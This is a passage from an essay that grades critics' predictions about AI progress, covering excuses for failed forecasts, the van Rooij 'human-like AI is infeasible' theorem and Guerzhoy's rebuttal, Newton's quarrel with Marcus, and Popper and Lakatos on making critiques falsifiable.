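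| Right but early | "The crash is just taking longer" | The delay is short and the stated cause is at work |
| Nobody can predict such things | "Nobody can time a bubble" | The forecaster said so beforehand and hedged |
| It was the right mistake to make | "Better to doubt AI too much than too little" | The opposite mistake would have cost more |
| The unlikely outcome came up | "I did give it a 10% chance" | The forecaster's 10% events happen about 10% of the time |

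By this standard, ChatGPT is a bad excuse for a failed forecast of an AI winter. Anyone who predicts an AI winter is making a claim about what AI companies will produce, and that claim rules out a popular product like ChatGPT.

Marcus has a respectable version of the "right mistake" defence. He wrote in 2024 that he would bet a lot on language models giving diminishing returns "now or very soon", but wouldn't bet the entire species on it. He said that even a 5% chance that he was wrong was reason enough to start on regulation and a global treaty. A government that followed this advice would have been better prepared for 2026 than one that acted on his forecast alone, but the advice doesn't make the forecast any more accurate.

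The excuse that critics of AI need most often is that they were right but early. It is sometimes fair, but only if the cause they named is visibly at work and the wait isn't so long that the event would probably have happened anyway. In the past, the chance of an AI winter beginning in any given year has been about 3%. At that rate, the chance of a new one is about 14% within five years, 60% within 30 and 78% within 50. Someone who expects a winter within five years and sees one after 30 has therefore shown very little foresight. Being early is even harder to excuse in advice about timing, because telling people to sell a share three years before it peaks is bad advice even if the share eventually falls.

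Some claims can't be defended as merely early. Luu quotes a friend who was amazed that readers say "Zitron isn't wrong, he's just early!" in discussions of Zitron's claim that models had stopped improving. Later events can't make that claim true, because the models of 2026 are better than those of 2024.

Luu compares Zitron with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who wrote in 1968 that India could not possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980. India's harvests grew quickly, and it fed them. Luu had guessed that Ehrlich would say his warnings had helped to avert the famine, or that the world had been lucky. Instead, Ehrlich was still defending his warnings in 2015, when he said that his language "would be even more apocalyptic today".

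Enthusiasts ask for the same leeway. Karpf expects that if AI replaces radiologists after 10 or 20 years, people will give Geoffrey Hinton full credit for predicting five. Karpf would rather give wrong predictions less leeway the more powerful their backers are. That is a sensible way to decide whom to watch, since a promise backed by billions of dollars can do more harm, but a poor way to decide who was right, because the same forecast would get a different grade depending on who made it.

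### A proof that human-like AI is infeasible

Most critics who call something impossible argue from examples. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) instead present a theorem, which they say proves that nobody can feasibly produce human-like AI by machine learning. They conclude that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, or even like one substantial part of it, such as language or reasoning.

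They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data about human behaviour. Each item pairs a situation *s* with something that a person did in it, and Dr Ingenia can draw as many items as necessary from a distribution *D*. Dr Ingenia may use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program *A*, below a certain size, for which

**Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε**

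Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *Bₛ* is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation *s*, and *ε* is a small margin. If there are eight possible behaviours and a person might show two of them, guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Dr Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better than that, and the method doesn't have to find such a program every time.

The proof goes by contradiction:

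1. Take a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A computer receives pairs of inputs and yes-or-no answers, along with a promise. Either some short, fast program predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The computer has to say which.
2. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable, meaning that the work grows out of control as the inputs get longer. (Results of this kind assume, as nearly all computer scientists do, that a large family of hard problems has no fast solution.)
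3. Suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast method for learning human behaviour.
4. Run that method on the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance several times, and test the best resulting program on fresh pairs.
5. If it beats chance, a perfect program exists, and otherwise none does. Dr Ingenia's method has now solved an intractable problem quickly, so no such method can exist.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap at step 4. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce *D* as the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof it is any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. A method might learn human behaviour very well and still be useless on the pairs in Perfect-vs-Chance, which have nothing to do with people. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists have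 known since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy illustrates the point by replacing "human behaviour" in the theorem with "whether a picture is brighter than average grey". Every step of the proof still works, so it would also show that no machine can feasibly learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones, which is one of the easiest things a machine can learn.

Van Rooij and colleagues say that their result is a lower limit on the difficulty, because real engineers have worse data than Dr Ingenia. Guerzhoy answers that they made the task easier in some respects but much harder in another, by requiring the method to cope with any pattern. Van Rooij and colleagues also give some weight to the condition that a computer can sample from *D* quickly, but that condition still allows strings of nonsense that no person would produce.

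One possible repair to the proof is to argue that people can follow any procedure, including those that scramble information beyond recovery, so human behaviour must contain patterns that no machine can learn. Guerzhoy doubts that this would work, because people can't hold long calculations in their heads and have to write down the steps. If the data include those notes, learning gets easier. Without the notes, the task may become like guessing a message encrypted with a secret key, which neither a machine nor a person could do.

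A repaired proof would also need to define "human-like" exactly and allow for learning methods suited to their subject, as some neural networks are to images. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that anyone can build human-like AI, since he hasn't shown that human behaviour is learnable. His objection still looks decisive, and the theorem doesn't help settle whether human-like AI can be built.

Some evidence does bear on it. GPT-6.2 Astra plainly meets Dr Ingenia's low standard for one narrow human behaviour, writing the next word, where the situation is the text so far. Van Rooij and colleagues say that real systems fail to meet even that standard. By figures that OpenAI published in November 2026, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 47% in a sample of the company's own code. Blind guessing among the tens of thousands of tokens that a model can choose from would give less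 than 0.01%. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that the theorem is about what happens as situations become more complex. Researchers could test this by measuring whether models match people much less well, or the resources needed grow explosively, as situations get longer and more varied. A mathematician could also try to prove that some important part of human behaviour contains an unlearnable pattern.

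Van Rooij and colleagues, however, have made it hard for such tests to count against their claim. They write that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is "not testing it critically enough". By that reasoning, an AI that failed a test would support their claim, while one that passed would only show that the test was too easy. To make the claim possible to disprove, they would have to name a sufficiently critical test before anyone runs it.

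The major proofs of 2026 don't settle the matter, because a system could surpass every mathematician without resembling one. For the same reason, the theorem would be of limited use even if it were sound. A government planning for AI's effects needs to know what the systems can do, and they could do a great deal without being human-like.

### Newton's charge that sceptics call AI fake

In *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* (December 2024), the technology journalist Casey Newton accused sceptics of a similar immunity to evidence. He wrote that critics who work on AI or study it closely mostly think it is "real and dangerous", while outside critics think it is "fake and sucks". He pointed out that ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users, and listed things AI had done that year, such as recreating the lost voice of a patient with a wasting disease. He said sceptics were "staring at the floor"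 of what AI could do while its developers raised the ceiling.

Newton borrowed his account of how critics keep this up from Scott Alexander. In it, a company shows off a new model, and a critic, usually Marcus, finds simple tasks it fails and says they need true intelligence. A bigger model then does those tasks, and the critic finds slightly harder ones. By 2023, Newton wrote, GPT-4 could answer all the prompts Marcus had used against earlier models.

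Newton acknowledged that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly", but thought his arguments were very useful to people who do. Marcus was furious. He had emailed Newton hours before the essay appeared to say that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would come but would need new ideas. He told Newton, about progress so far, that "babies double in size every month or two until they don't". He also expected language models to survive as one tool among many rather than vanish like the digital collectibles Newton compared them to.

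Marcus's best point was that Newton had offered a false choice, since a stupid system can still be dangerous if people use it to make propaganda or trust it to aim a weapon. Karpf said much the same, and readily agreed that GPT-4 was far more capable than GPT-3. He also thought Newton was counting only the critics' mistakes and ignoring those of enthusiasts, who had promised that made-up answers would soon disappear and that GPT-5 would arrive by the summer of 2024.

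Others objected to the sorting itself. Willison (2024) linked to a reply by Benjamin Riley, who counted at least nine groups of sceptics and placed Willison among the technical sceptics, who enjoy finding what the models can't do. In Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences*, another critic complained that people who resist the industry's story are called Luddites and are often heard only once the harm is obvious.

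"Fake and sucks" misdescribes Marcus and Karpf. It fits Zitron better, at least if Piper is right about Zitron's layers of doubt. Once Marcus had corrected the record, his actual view was easier to test than the caricature. He wrote that he had often speculated that the rapid progress of 2019 to 2023 might slow down for five years. Progress did not slow down, and on Epoch AI's index it had already begun to speed up eight months before he wrote that.

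### Popper and Lakatos

Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if it rules out something people could observe. "No pure language model will add three and five" meets this test, and GPT-3 proved it wrong. Popper would count the claim's openness to refutation as a merit, because people can learn something when a risky theory fails. "The bubble will burst" fails the test when it comes with no date, because no observation could prove it wrong.

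Popper thought that Marxism had once been testable. He wrote that when its early predictions failed, its followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. A critic who stops attaching dates to predictions after several dated ones have failed is doing something similar on a small scale.

Imre Lakatos thought Popper's test was too quick to reject a theory after a single failure. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the path Newton's laws predicted. They kept Newton's laws and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but never found it. Lakatos concluded that scientists may protect the core of a theory by changing the assumptions around it, as long as the changes lead to new predictions and some of these come true. If the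 changes only explain away past failures, the theory is degenerating.

Judged by whether his arguments led to new predictions, Marcus's record is mixed. His core view is that deep learning alone won't produce general intelligence. His advice to combine it with explicit symbols led to a new prediction, that tools such as calculators and proof checkers would help, and they did. His later claim that his 2022 essay had been about AGI all along led to no new predictions.

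Collins and Thorne put their theory at risk, as Lakatos wanted theorists to do, by making a prediction about their goat puzzle. But ChatGPT had already solved a variant of the puzzle, and their theory couldn't explain that success.

The sociology of expectations does fairly well, because its core claim about promises and money held for AI too. That prediction wasn't very risky, since few people would have bet against it.

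### Two critiques that could fail

Bender and Hanna wrote that "this bubble will burst, with luck sooner rather than later". A version that could fail needs an event, a date and a number. AI shares were already falling in December 2026, so spending is a fairer thing to measure than prices:

> There is a 60% chance that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together will spend less than $370 billion on capital projects in at least one calendar year from 2027 to 2029.

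That is half of what they planned to spend in 2026. The 60% is only a suggestion, since Bender and Hanna gave no probability. The historical rate of AI winters implies about a 9% chance of one within three years, so 60% would be a bold forecast. If it came true, its squared error would be 0.16, against 0.83 for the historical rate. If it failed, the errors would be 0.36 and 0.01.

Marcus's claim that nobody has "robustly solved" the reasoning failures of language models needs a test that captures the word "robustly". He complains that models learn a published example and then miss slight variations on it, so the variations should be part of the test:

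> There is a 70% chance that on 31 December 2028 the best AI model on sale will score below the median adult on 300 unpublished questions about physical, causal and psychological reasoning. Each question comes in five wordings and earns credit only if all five are answered correctly.

Marcus could choose half of the question writers, and someone who disagrees with him could choose the rest. The adults would see the same five wordings, because people get careless too. If the model matched the adults, Marcus would have to give up his claim about those three kinds of reasoning, but he could still say that AGI needs new ideas.
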